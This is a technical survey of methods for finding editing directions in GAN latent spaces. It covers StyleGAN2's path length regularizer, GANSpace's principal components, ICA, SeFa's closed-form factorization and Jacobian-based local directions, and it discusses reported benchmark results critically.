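If we hold Σsᵢ² fixed, the only term in the loss that can vary is E‖Sx‖. Because E‖Sx‖ is a concave, symmetric function of the squared singular values, it is largest, and the loss smallest, when they are all equal.

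Since a is the same for the whole of W, the best possible generator also has the same singular values at every code. Its Jacobian then stretches every direction by the same factor everywhere, so the mapping is an isometry up to scale.

### What the loss mainly controls

The minimum is at equal singular values, but the loss rises only slightly when they become unequal. Suppose that the squared singular values at some code add up to a², and that k of them are equal while the rest are zero. The loss is then approximately a²/(2k):

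| Directions that change the image | Loss |
|---|---|
| 512 | a²/1024 |
| 256 | a²/512 |
| 50 | a²/100 |
| 10 | a²/20 |

If the image does not respond to half of all directions, the loss rises by only about a²/1024. An error in the overall size of the Jacobian raises it far more. If all 512 singular values are 10% too large, the loss rises by about a²/100, and an error of just 3% raises it as much as losing half the directions.

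The natural measure of overall size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Kelkar and Anastasio (2021), in *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models*, note that ‖Jᵀy‖ concentrates around this norm when y has many dimensions, so they treat the regularizer as a condition that the norm be nearly the same at every code. In a StyleGAN2 they trained on brain scans, the norm averaged about 80.1 with a spread of about 16.7, or a fifth of the average. They drew a separate code for each layer, so this result does not carry over exactly to W, but it suggests that even the overall size stays only roughly constant.

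### Rotating W leaves the loss unchanged

Let R be any rotation of W. We can replace every code w with Rw and have the synthesis network first undo the rotation. The images stay the same, and the new Jacobian is JRᵀ = US(RV)ᵀ, which has the same singular values as J, so the loss is also the same. A generator in which one coordinate of w sets head pose and another sets hair colour therefore has the same loss as a rotated version in which every coordinate affects both.

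The regularizer thus cannot align factors of variation with the axes of W. Any preference for particular axes must come from elsewhere, such as the last step of the mapping network, which applies a simple function to each of the 512 coordinates separately.

Isometry would still help in one respect, because it preserves angles. If opening the mouth and recolouring the background affect different pixels, the two image changes are perpendicular, and under isometry the corresponding directions in W would be too. Perpendicular directions could then be pure, but isometry does not identify which ones are. It makes all the singular values equal, so any set of 512 perpendicular directions is a valid set of right singular vectors. In the toy generator, the pure pose direction (0.6, 0.8) comes first because its singular value is 10 and the other is 5. If both were 7, a direction that turned the head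 and lightened the hair together would be equally valid. Methods that rank directions by their singular values in pixel space can therefore work only to the extent that the regularizer leaves those values unequal.

### Straight lines under perfect isometry

A path in W produces a path of images, whose length we can measure by adding up the pixel changes along it. An isometric generator multiplies the length of every path by the same constant. The shortest path between two codes is a straight line, so following it would morph one face into another with the least total pixel change the generator can achieve, without passing through unrelated images.

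Karras and colleagues doubt that a truly isometric generator could represent all the necessary images. Just as no flat map preserves all distances on a sphere, no isometry from the flat space W can cover the set of realistic faces if that set is curved in a similar way. The loss is computed only at codes that the mapping network produces, so it does not directly constrain the generator along the parts of a line that cross empty regions of W.

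A short path in pixels isn't necessarily natural, either. Changing a large, plain background alters more pixel values than changing an expression, but a viewer may care more about the expression. Karras and colleagues suggest that a later version could measure change with learned image features instead of pixels.

### What changed in StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2 introduced the regularizer as one of several changes, which Karras and colleagues added one after another. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it, and lower values are better throughout.

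| Generator | Faces, FID | Faces, PPL | Cars, FID | Cars, PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 | 3.27 | 1484.5 |
| Weight demodulation | 4.39 | 175.4 | 3.04 | 862.4 |
| Lazy regularization | 4.38 | 158.0 | 2.83 | 981.6 |
| Path length regularizer | 4.34 | 122.5 | 3.43 | 651.2 |
| New network architectures | 3.31 | 124.5 | 3.19 | 471.2 |
| Larger networks (StyleGAN2) | 2.84 | 145.0 | 2.32 | 415.5 |

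The regularizer cut PPL by 22% on faces and 34% on cars. FID hardly changed on faces, but on cars FID worsened from 2.83 to 3.43 and recall fell from 0.493 to 0.452. Karras and colleagues see a trade-off between FID and PPL on less structured datasets, such as the car photographs, which vary more in viewpoint and background than the aligned portraits.

The regularizer accounts for less than a third of the total fall in PPL on cars. Weight demodulation, which replaced the normalization in the first StyleGAN, accounts for more. These shares could differ if the changes were made in another order. The table also does not report how much results vary between training runs, so a difference as small as that between 4.38 and 4.34 may be chance.

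Karras and colleagues also tested spectral normalization, which limits the largest singular value of each layer's weights, on faces, and trained some of these networks without weight demodulation. These runs include two further comparisons with and without the path length regularizer. In one, the regularizer lowered PPL from 394.9 to 162.6, while FID rose from 3.33 to 3.38. In the other, PPL fell from 394.4 to 217.1 and FID rose from 3.22 to 3.36. The regularizer thus improves smoothness by a large amount and consistently, while its effect on FID is small on faces and mostly unfavourable.

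Karras and colleagues also measured the singular values of the Jacobian at random codes. In networks trained with the regularizer, the values were closer together, especially for cars, but still unequal. None of these measurements tests whether a direction in W changes only one factor.

### Finding the code of a given image

Editing an existing photograph by adding αn to its code requires first finding that code, a step called inversion. Karras and colleagues start from the average code and adjust it over 1,000 steps to reduce the perceptual distance between the generated image and the photograph. They also adjust the generator's noise inputs, with a penalty that prevents these inputs from storing a copy of the photograph.

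Inversion is easier when the singular values are similar. Suppose we search for a code in the toy generator by gradient descent on half the squared error in head angle and hair lightness. Each step multiplies an error by 1 − ηs², where η is the step size and s is the singular value. With η = 0.01, one step removes all of the head error (s = 10) but only a quarter of the hair error (s = 5). Raising η above 0.02 would shrink the hair error faster but make the head error grow. If the singular values were equal, one step size would suit both.

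Karras and colleagues could recover the codes of StyleGAN2's own images so accurately that they could almost always tell whether a given image came from that generator. With the first StyleGAN, they often found a reasonably close match, but the backgrounds differed. Real photographs still came out visibly changed in StyleGAN2, possibly because W contains no code for them. The comparison is between two complete systems, so it cannot isolate the regularizer's contribution.

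*Shape, Pose, and Appearance from a Single Image via Bootstrapped Radiance* (2022) tests the regularizer more directly, using a generator of three-dimensional objects built around StyleGAN2. An encoder estimates the latent code, and gradient descent refines it. For cars, the researchers compared generators trained with and without the regularizer, raising the learning rate of the refinement up to twentyfold. With the regularizer, reconstructions improved in almost the same way at every rate until they began to overfit the input view. Without it, the results diverged and worsened quickly at high rates. The regularized generator could therefore invert an image in as few as 10 steps.

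### Later models

Most later GANs that build on StyleGAN dropped the regularizer or restricted its use. Karras and colleagues disabled it in StyleGAN3 and found that restoring it worsened FID from 4.62 to 5.00 in the translation-equivariant version and from 4.50 to 5.98 in the version that is also rotation-equivariant.

Karras and colleagues object that the regularizer conflicts with StyleGAN3's main purpose of making fine detail move with the object it belongs to. When a furry head moves slightly, the scene barely changes, but each hair shifts and thousands of pixel values change. A penalty on pixel changes therefore encourages the generator to leave the hairs where they are while the head moves underneath. With the regularizer on, the generator nevertheless scored slightly better on its ability to shift the picture. They suspect that this was a side effect of blurrier images, and suggest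 that a better regularizer would encourage neighbouring features to move together.

Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, trained a StyleGAN3 generator on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from a thousand categories. With the regularizer on, training became unstable and sometimes diverged. They kept the regularizer because it makes inversion easier, but avoided the instability by switching it on only after the first 200,000 training images.

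The regularizer was also dropped because of the computation it requires. EG3D, the three-dimensional generator on which the car experiment builds, omits it, and *Shape, Pose, and Appearance from a Single Image via Bootstrapped Radiance* says that differentiating a second time through the full network takes a prohibitive amount of computation. The paper uses a lighter version that stops at an intermediate stage, before the part of the network that computes colours and surfaces.

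*Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) presents GigaGAN, a text-to-image generator with a billion parameters. GigaGAN has a mapping network and weight demodulation but uses neither mixing regularization nor the path length regularizer. The paper describes its latent space as disentangled, based on sample images made by style mixing, but style mixing can work even if no direction in W changes only one factor.

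Huang and colleagues removed the regularizer in the same step as the mapping network and styles, and they describe the regularizer as an aid to image manipulation. Their good FID is therefore not evidence for or against its value for editing. The first StyleGAN had no path length regularizer either, and Shen and colleagues still found usable editing directions in its W space.

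## GANSpace: principal components of latent codes

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds directions in W by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to a large sample of latent codes, without the attribute labels that Shen and colleagues needed. The method works on an already trained generator, and a person only has to look at the resulting directions and name the useful ones.

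### The algorithm for StyleGAN

The procedure for StyleGAN has three steps:

1. Draw a million random codes z and pass each through the mapping network to get a code w.
2. Compute the principal components of these codes and make them the columns of a matrix V, in order of variance.
3. Edit an image by replacing its code w with w′ = w + Vx, where x is a list of slider settings that all start at zero.

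Moving only slider k gives w + xₖvₖ, the linear edit from the introduction with vₖ as the direction. Computing the principal components takes about two minutes on a fast desktop computer, because it uses only the mapping network and generates no images.

PCA on Z would find no meaningful directions, because codes in Z vary equally along every direction. Any set of 512 perpendicular directions fits them equally well, so the set that PCA returns depends on which codes happen to be sampled. The distribution of the finished images does have structure, but Härkönen and colleagues consider it too complex to analyse directly. W has more structure than Z, because the mapping network can spread codes further along some directions than others, but its distribution is simpler than that of the images. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) applies PCA locally. PCA on a small cloud of W codes around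 one image's code gives the leading singular vectors of the mapping network's Jacobian at that point, so each image gets its own directions.

PCA alone does not guarantee that a direction of large variance in W has a large effect on the image. One could apply an invertible change of coordinates to W and undo it at the input to the synthesis network. The images would stay the same, but the principal components would correspond to different edits. StyleGAN2's path length regularizer reduces this freedom by encouraging equal steps in W to change the image equally. To the extent that it succeeds, the directions along which codes vary most are also those along which images vary most. The regularizer isn't essential, however, since Härkönen and colleagues also found useful components in versions of the first StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, landscapes and paintings.

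PCA can return only perpendicular directions, but this may not be much of a limitation in practice. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* fitted directions to samples balanced across attributes and found that the directions were nearly perpendicular, even without that constraint. The paper suggests this as a possible reason for GANSpace's success.

### The longer route for BigGAN

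BigGAN generates photographs of a chosen ImageNet category and has no mapping network, so there is no W to analyse. Härkönen and colleagues instead apply PCA inside the generator and carry the result back to Z. They fix the category, pass random codes zⱼ through the first linear layer and record its outputs yⱼ. PCA on these outputs gives components V and a mean μ, and each output then has coordinates xⱼ = Vᵀ(yⱼ − μ). With a fresh sample of codes, they find the matrix U that best predicts the codes from the coordinates:

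U = argmin Σⱼ ‖Uxⱼ − zⱼ‖²

Each column of U is a direction in Z that corresponds to one component, and the edit is z′ = z + Ux.

The toy generator from the introduction can serve as the first layer. Its outputs vary most along head angle, so the first coordinate is x₁ = 6z₁ + 8z₂, which has a standard deviation of 10. Least squares gives u₁ = (0.06, 0.08). Moving the slider by one standard deviation adds (0.6, 0.8), the first right singular vector of the toy Jacobian, to the code.

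The same holds for any linear layer. With unlimited samples, the columns of U are the right singular vectors of the layer's weight matrix, each divided by its singular value. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli, 2020) computes these vectors directly from the weights, which took 327 milliseconds on a large BigGAN. The paper gives GANSpace's time on that model as 14 hours, though Härkönen and colleagues report about an hour and a half. It also describes GANSpace's directions as non-orthogonal, although the regression should return nearly orthogonal ones for a purely linear layer.

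Härkönen and colleagues chose the first linear layer because its outputs are the first to vary more in some directions than in others, and because later layers gave less useful controls. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) helps explain why such an early layer is informative. The study found that BigGAN's later layers also strongly amplified the directions that its first few layers amplified most. This agreement disappeared in a copy of the network with shuffled weights.

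The components also carried over between categories. One component computed for huskies shifted the object sideways and another zoomed, and both had the same effect in every other category tested. These two components looked similar to directions that an earlier method had learned from artificially shifted and zoomed pictures. Later components depended more on the category. For example, a direction that made the picture bluer could make the scene look like winter in one category and night in another.

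### Restricting an edit to some layers

Many components change several image attributes at once, but an editor can narrow the effect by adding a component at only some of StyleGAN's 18 layers. Härkönen and colleagues write E(vᵢ, j–k) for an edit that moves along component vᵢ only at layers j to k. They number components and layers from zero, so v₁ is the second component and layers 0–2 are the first three.

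In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, moving along v₁ at every layer turns the head and also changes the person's apparent gender. The restricted edit E(v₁, 0–2) mostly just rotates the head, with much less change in gender and identity. This fits the earlier finding that the coarsest layers set pose while later ones set finer features and colour. Component v₄ changes lighting, age and hairstyle together, but E(v₄, 5–17), which leaves out the early layers, mainly changes the lighting. E(v₁₀, 7–8) changes hair colour, and E(v₁₁, 0–4) changes the height of the hair above the forehead.

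BigGAN can be edited in the same way because it feeds parts of its latent code to intermediate layers as well as the first. Changing these inputs separately gave controls for foliage, cloud cover and time of day. Härkönen and colleagues judged the layers' effects to be more entangled than StyleGAN's because BigGAN was not trained with different codes at different layers.

### What the components control

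In all the models Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes in geometry and viewpoint appeared in roughly the first 20 components. Later components changed details and overall appearance but mostly preserved the layout. On faces, the geometric changes were limited to rotations in the first three components, because the FFHQ portraits are aligned to nearly the same position.

Describing a face takes more components. The first 100 account for 85% of the variance in W, the first 200 for 92.5% and the first 400 for 98.5%. Härkönen and colleagues projected random codes onto the first 100 components and discarded the other 412. The images kept nearly all of the face's overall appearance, and the discarded components only made small adjustments to shape and tone.

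Another experiment tested whether the leading components behave differently from random directions. In a StyleGAN2 trained on cats, Härkönen and colleagues fixed a code's first eight principal coordinates and drew the remaining 504 at random. This changed the cat's appearance but not its pose. Fixing the coordinates along eight random directions did not preserve the pose. The separation is less clean for aligned pictures such as the portraits, where the first few components often change the person's identity as well as the geometry.

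Components also differ in how far an edit can go before the image looks unrealistic. The first ten or so work within about two standard deviations of the mean. E(v₃₇, 0–4), an edit along a later component that makes the face rounder, works up to 20 standard deviations. This is partly because later components have smaller standard deviations in W.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for these controls is mostly pictures. Härkönen and colleagues explored the components with sliders, chose the layer ranges by hand and named the edits themselves. With 512 components and 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers, there are more than 87,000 possible edits, and a selection of good ones does not show how many of the rest are useless. For comparison, they show 20 random directions beside the first 20 components. They argue that nearly every random direction should include some motion, whereas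 PCA confines motion to the early components. This seems plausible, but they did not search layer-restricted random directions as thoroughly as they searched the components.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, object to the manual work and note that it may never produce a control for the attribute a user wants. Other researchers who compared GANSpace with their own methods found that its directions were still entangled. In *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs* (2021), GANSpace's direction for nodding the head also changed hair colour. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) examined the top ten components of a StyleGAN2 model and found that edits to gender, age or eyeglasses also altered features such as the background and face position.

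*Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* trained StyleGAN2 on four datasets of artificial images whose true factors are known, then computed the first ten principal components of 20,000 W codes. An encoder learned to predict an image's coordinates along these components. The researchers scored the result by the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures how much more the most informative coordinate reveals about a factor than the second most informative one, with 1 as a perfect score. GANSpace's average scores on the four datasets ranged from 0.143 to 0.190. SeFa, a method that derives directions from the generator's weights, scored higher on three of them.

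*Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (Ren, Tao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on three of the datasets and obtained similar averages, from 0.121 to 0.163. These scores are low, but models trained specifically for disentanglement also scored low. GANSpace roughly matched the best of those models on two datasets. On the third, a set of simple coloured shapes, it scored less than half as high as the better ones.

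Neither study tests GANSpace exactly as its users apply it. Both use a single w for all layers, so GANSpace cannot benefit from restricting edits to certain layers. MIG also gives a lower score when two coordinates carry the same factor, although this redundancy does no harm in image editing.

### Entanglements from the training data

Some entanglements match associations in the training photographs. Making a car sportier tends to turn the background into an open road, and turning a dog's head opens its mouth. For faces, *SC2GAN* (2023) measured correlations between attributes in both the FFHQ photographs and StyleGAN's output. It gives eyeglasses and age as an example of attributes whose directions in W are likely to be similar. PCA cannot separate this kind of association from a single factor because it uses only the spread of the codes.

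The effect of an edit can also depend on the starting image. In StyleGAN2, the edit for a beard changes only male faces and the edit for lipstick only female ones. The edit E(v₂₀, 6) adds wrinkles to adults' faces but not to a child's. Härkönen and colleagues also combined two components that roughly control masculinity and age. These worked independently over most of their range, but no setting produced a masculine little boy.

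The effect of these directions depends on the image, so they are not globally disentangled. A better search might not help, because the generator may be unable to produce the missing combination. Härkönen and colleagues suggest using the edits to discover such biases in a generator.

### The near-independent coordinates of W

PCA makes the coordinates uncorrelated, but uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other. For example, two coordinates might tend to be far from their averages in the same images, whether above or below. Härkönen and colleagues measured the mutual information between pairs of principal coordinates in a million new codes for faces. It was between 0 and 0.3 bits, compared with 6.9 to 8.7 bits of entropy in each coordinate, so any two coordinates are almost independent.

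Each coordinate that Härkönen and colleagues plotted had a single peak and looked roughly Gaussian, with some asymmetry. The histograms showed no sign of separate clusters, such as one for people with glasses and one for people without, although the mapping network could have produced them. They suggest that 512 independent one-dimensional distributions, one for each component, could replace the mapping network as a source of codes.

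Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, found that the original coordinates of w had highly irregular distributions. They traced this to the mapping network's last operation, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 and leaves positive ones unchanged. When they undid this operation by multiplying the negative numbers by 5, the codes became close to Gaussian.

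Zhu, Abdal and colleagues tested how close the corrected codes are to a Gaussian distribution in *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* (2020). The codes had a single peak but failed two tests for a joint Gaussian distribution, and 219 of the 512 principal coordinates passed a test individually. Images generated from a Gaussian fitted to the corrected codes had an FID of 3.28, compared with 2.81 for StyleGAN2's own codes and 76.63 for a Gaussian fitted to W directly.

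A Gaussian fitted to W has the same mean and correlations as the real codes, so this poor FID means that W has structure that PCA cannot detect. W can have this structure even though the dependence between pairs of coordinates is weak, because there are 130,816 pairs and small dependencies can add up. Each principal coordinate can still look Gaussian on its own because it is a weighted sum of 512 numbers, and such sums tend towards a bell shape even when the numbers are skewed.

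### Replacing PCA with independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses some of the structure that PCA ignores. It searches for directions along which the coordinates are as independent as possible, and these need not be perpendicular in W. ICA requires non-Gaussian data because, once exactly Gaussian codes are rescaled to equal variance, every rotation gives equally independent coordinates and ICA cannot choose among them. *OptGAN* (2022) applied ICA to the weights of a text-to-image GAN, on the grounds that principal components are uncorrelated but not independent.

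Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, compared the two methods within GANSpace. They used a StyleGAN2 and a much smaller GAN, both trained on FFHQ. For each test they generated 1,000 faces, applied one randomly chosen edit to each and computed the FID between the original and edited sets. They drew the strength of each edit at random from a range of −3 to 3 or −6 to 6.

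| Generator | Method | Components | FID, strength up to 3 | FID, strength up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | PCA | 500 | 25.26 | 33.33 |
| StyleGAN2 | ICA | 20 | 25.48 | 35.16 |
| StyleGAN2 | ICA | 100 | 20.13 | 25.43 |
| Smaller GAN | PCA | 500 | 20.41 | 24.33 |
| Smaller GAN | ICA | 500 | 20.44 | 24.13 |
| Smaller GAN | ICA | 1,000 | 20.92 | 23.82 |

With 20 components, ICA did slightly worse than PCA on StyleGAN2, and with 100 it did clearly better. Palaev and colleagues conclude that ICA improves edit quality if the number of components is well chosen. They also report that ICA found directions for body weight, brightness and background that PCA had not.

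The FID here measures only how much the edits changed the set of images, so an edit that did nothing would score best. The lower scores with 100 components could therefore reflect cleaner edits or just weaker ones. Palaev and colleagues judged disentanglement by eye and found that ICA with 100 components separated the factors in StyleGAN2 much better than ICA with 20, but that going from 500 to 1,000 components on the smaller GAN helped only slightly. They analysed the smaller GAN's first layer because that generator has no W, and they attribute the difference to that layer having no underlying independent components for ICA to recover.

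## Closed-form factorization: directions read from the weights

SeFa, short for semantic factorization, computes its directions directly from the weights of a trained generator. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, observe that a GAN usually begins by multiplying the latent code by a fixed matrix, and they take the directions that this matrix stretches most. The calculation takes less than a second per model and requires no training or sampling, whereas GANSpace needs a large sample of codes.

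### The derivation

Let A be the matrix and b the constant vector of the first operation, so that a code w becomes y = Aw + b. After an edit, the result is

A(w + αn) + b = y + αAn

The edit adds αAn whatever the starting image. If An were zero, the image would not change at all. Shen and Zhou therefore treat a direction as important if An is long, and look for the vector n that maximizes

‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, subject to nᵀn = 1

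Introducing a Lagrange multiplier λ and setting the derivative to zero gives AᵀAn = λn. The solution must therefore be an eigenvector of AᵀA, a vector that AᵀA only rescales. Its eigenvalue λ equals ‖An‖², so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If we want k directions and require only that each have length 1, the optimum is k copies of the best one. Shen and Zhou instead take the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues, which are perpendicular to one another. These are right singular vectors of A, and the eigenvalues are the squares of the corresponding singular values.

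In StyleGAN, A comes from the affine transformations that turn w into a style. Each layer has its own matrix, and SeFa stacks the matrices of the chosen layers, giving 512 columns and one row for every number in those layers' styles. AᵀA is then the sum of each chosen layer's own AᵀA, so the directions are a compromise among those layers and change with the choice. GANSpace computes one set of directions and restricts the layers at which they act. For PGGAN, A is the weight matrix of the layer that turns z into the first 4 × 4 grid. BigGAN feeds the code into both the start of the network and later layers, so SeFa combines the two cases.

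The public code for SeFa scales each row of A to length 1 before factorizing, a step missing from the derivation. Every style number then has equal weight, and a direction ranks high if it changes many style numbers, even if it changes each one only weakly.

### SeFa and PCA on the same code

Suppose w has two independent coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and AᵀA is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 16).

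| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the codes | 9 | 1 |
| Squared change in style per unit step | 1 | 16 |
| Variance of the styles (product of the two) | 9 | 16 |

PCA on the codes ranks directions by how widely the mapping network spreads codes along them, so it ranks the first axis highest. SeFa ranks the second axis highest because it measures how sensitive the styles are to a direction, even if codes hardly vary that way. The difference affects how far an edit can go. A step of three units is one standard deviation along the first axis but three along the second, and the generator received few codes that far out in training.

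SeFa's ranking, like PCA's, depends on how the coordinates are scaled. If we multiplied the second coordinate by 4 and divided the matching column of A by 4, every image would stay the same. But the codes would have variances 9 and 16, and AᵀA would be the identity matrix, so PCA would rank the second axis first and SeFa would rank the two axes equally. Only the product in the last row would stay the same.

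SeFa and GANSpace can disagree in W because the mapping network stretches the distribution of codes. In Z, the product gives the same order as SeFa, so GANSpace's longer procedure for BigGAN should find the same directions.

### How many directions have a visible meaning

Shen and Zhou asked ten annotators to judge the top 50 directions for each of three groups of layers, using 2,000 generated images per dataset. The published table gives two numbers per cell. Its caption describes the first as the number of directions with an obvious effect and the second as the number with a recognizable meaning. These labels are probably swapped, because the second number is never the smaller one, and a direction can hardly have a recognizable meaning without a visible effect. On that reading, the table shows how many of the directions with an obvious effect were also meaningful:

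| Dataset | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–5 | Layers 6 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anime faces | 12 of 12 | 26 of 26 | 38 of 50 |
| Cats | 14 of 15 | 21 of 28 | 47 of 50 |
| Cars | 10 of 10 | 16 of 22 | 22 of 34 |
| Churches | 15 of 15 | 18 of 26 | 48 of 50 |
| Street scenes | 9 of 9 | 12 of 18 | 15 of 36 |

In the earliest layers, only 61 of the 250 directions changed the image obviously, but 60 of those were meaningful. In the late layers, 220 changed it obviously and 170 were meaningful. Over all the layers, people recognized a meaning in 43% of the directions. As in style mixing, different layers control different attributes. For cars, the early layers mostly control rotation, the middle ones shape and the late ones colour. The study did not include random directions, so we can't tell from it how much better the eigenvectors are than random ones.

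### SeFa against InterFaceGAN, and the missing eyeglasses

Shen and Zhou compared closed-form factorization with InterFaceGAN, the supervised method from the introduction, on the same PGGAN face generator. They moved 2,000 random codes along each direction and used a network trained on labelled photographs to measure the average change in five attribute scores.

| Intended attribute | InterFaceGAN: change in it | Largest side effect | SeFa: change in it | Largest side effect |
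|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | age −0.09 | 0.51 | gender −0.11 |
| Gender | 0.59 | age +0.20 | 0.55 | age +0.46 |
| Age | 0.50 | gender +0.35 | 0.34 | gender −0.25 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.24 | gender +0.37 | 0.09 | gender +0.55 |
| Smile | 0.60 | gender −0.07 | 0.42 | eyeglasses −0.16 |

SeFa nearly matches InterFaceGAN, a supervised method, on pose. Its gender direction is almost as strong as InterFaceGAN's but ages the face more than twice as much.

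SeFa has no separate eyeglasses direction here. In the full table, its rows for gender and eyeglasses are identical in all five scores, so the same direction must have been used for both. (The accompanying text says age and eyeglasses share a direction, but those rows differ.) Shen and Zhou attribute this to the presence of glasses not being a large variation. A direction n that only added glasses would give a short An, so maximizing ‖An‖² would favour directions that change the whole head. This explanation is plausible, but they do not report ‖An‖ for InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction, which could test it. The generator may also contribute, since even the supervised eyeglasses direction changes gender more than glasses. On a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, SeFa did find a direction that adds or removes glasses, and it worked on real photographs after inversion.

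SeFa also found directions for hair colour, brightness and several hairstyles, for which InterFaceGAN had no classifiers. A hairstyle is hard to express as a yes-or-no label.

### SeFa against GANSpace

On the same FFHQ StyleGAN, SeFa changed the target attribute's score by 0.38 and GANSpace by 0.33. Across 2,000 edits, people chose SeFa over GANSpace 59% of the time as the method that had changed an attribute more adequately. FID was nearly equal, at 7.36 for SeFa and 7.43 for GANSpace, which Shen and Zhou expected because both methods use the same generator and the same linear edit. In their example images, SeFa's pose edit preserved identity and skin colour better than GANSpace's.

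The preference for SeFa is too large to be chance if the 2,000 judgments are independent. But edits along one direction share that direction's faults, so the effective number of comparisons is closer to the number of directions. SeFa's advantage is modest, as it was in the previous section's tests on artificial images, where SeFa scored higher than GANSpace on three of four datasets.

### The same factorization in BigGAN

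Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues, whose BigGAN running times appear in the previous section, independently arrived at the same use of singular vectors. A three-unit step along one of their first 50 directions changed the image 64% more, by a perceptual measure, than a step along one of GANSpace's. A larger change does not necessarily isolate a single effect better, but they also compared their directions with random ones and found that each random one mixed several effects, such as size, location and pose.

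Their paper adds a way to limit side effects. BigGAN draws small dogs anywhere in the picture but large dogs near the centre, so zooming in tends to move the dog. Given a zoom direction v, they choose a reference direction v_ref, normally the one with the smallest singular value, and let only these two coordinates of the code change:

(coordinate along v_ref, coordinate along v) = r(cos θ, sin θ)

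Here r stays fixed and θ increases. The code's length stays constant, so it does not drift into regions that are rare in training, and the coordinates along all other singular vectors keep their values. The edit ends at θ = 90°, when the component along v_ref has moved entirely to v. For Labradors, this walk shifted the dog by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for three other walks, but its zoom was slightly weaker.

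The weights can also supply a direction for a transformation that the user names in advance. Let P be the matrix that shifts the first layer's 4 × 4 grid by one cell. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues look for the vector q whose addition to the code comes closest, on average, to applying P:

q = (AᵀD²A)⁻¹AᵀD²(P − I)b

Random codes average to zero, so the average grid is the bias b. The step q moves b as close as possible to its shifted version, and the diagonal matrix D excludes the cells that the shift would have to fill from outside the picture. The effects of q were similar to those of directions learned by training on shifted and zoomed pictures, and q was about ten thousand times faster to compute.

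### The Jacobian of the whole generator

SeFa measures the change in the styles, but a user cares about the change in the image. If h is the part of the synthesis network that turns styles into pixels, then g(w) = h(Aw + b), and the chain rule gives the Jacobian of the image with respect to w:

J = HA, so JᵀJ = AᵀHᵀHA

H, the Jacobian of h, depends on the image. SeFa uses only A and ignores H, so its directions are the same for every image, but they match the singular vectors of J only in special cases, such as when H stretches all style changes equally. If StyleGAN2's path length regularizer worked perfectly, H would have to cancel the unequal stretching in A, and SeFa's ranking would be unrelated to how much the image changes.

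*A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* uses the full Jacobian J of the mapping from the random code z to the pixels. The Jacobian's singular vectors are valid only near the code where they are computed, so the method recomputes them at each step. It takes the k-th eigenvector of JᵀJ, flips its sign if it points backwards, and moves the code a small distance along it, so the steps trace a curved path.

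In a GAN trained on simple shapes, with only three latent dimensions for six factors, a square shrank along the first path, turned into a heart, grew again and then began to rotate. Each stretch of the path changed only one or two factors, but these differed from stretch to stretch. On faces, the path of the leading eigenvector changed head angle from one starting code, gender from another, hair length from a third and hair colour from a fourth. The leading eigenvector therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed factor, and an editor who wants to control pose has to find a direction for it again in each image.

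The paper addresses this with a training penalty that aligns the leading eigenvectors with the coordinate axes of Z, so that each coordinate has the same effect everywhere. On the shapes dataset, a GAN trained with this penalty scored 92.3 out of 100 on a disentanglement test. InfoGAN, which trains a network to recover part of the code from the image, scored 73.5. A β-VAE, which learns to reconstruct images through a restricted code, scored 99.2. On faces, neighbouring coordinates still had overlapping effects. In one model with 16 aligned coordinates, the first three all changed how dark the hair was, and the next three all involved smiling.

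*Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) presents ReSeFa, a method that restricts the Jacobian to part of the picture. A person must first draw a rough box around a region, such as the mouth, in one generated image. ReSeFa then maximizes the ratio of the squared length of the change inside the box to that of the change outside it, which also reduces to an eigenvector problem. Such a ratio can find both pure directions in the introduction's second toy generator, which methods limited to perpendicular directions cannot. Maximizing head change relative to hair change gives a multiple of (2, −1), and the reverse ratio gives a multiple of (−1, 2).

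### Directions that follow the curve of W

A long straight edit can leave the curved region that the mapping network's outputs occupy. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* uses the mapping network to compute a set of image-specific directions, called the Local Basis, that point along this region. For long edits, the method takes a short step in Z that produces the desired step in W, recomputes the basis, and continues along the new direction most similar to the last. Computing one basis takes about 0.05 seconds because it does not use the large synthesis network. The paper reports that finding a direction from the Jacobian of the whole generator took hours per image.

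The researchers compared the methods on a StyleGAN2 trained on faces by moving 10,000 codes along each method's first and second directions. For short edits, SeFa and GANSpace had low FIDs. At greater strengths, their FIDs rose sharply and the faces became badly distorted, while the Local Basis did much better, especially on curved paths. The researchers attribute the difference to straight edits leaving the region that the codes occupy. For SeFa, part of the difference may instead come from measuring strength as distance travelled in W. SeFa chooses the direction that changes the styles most per unit of distance, so moving the same distance along it probably makes a larger edit. In a more direct comparison of individual controls, GANSpace's eyeglasses edit also raised the head, but the most similar Local Basis direction did not.

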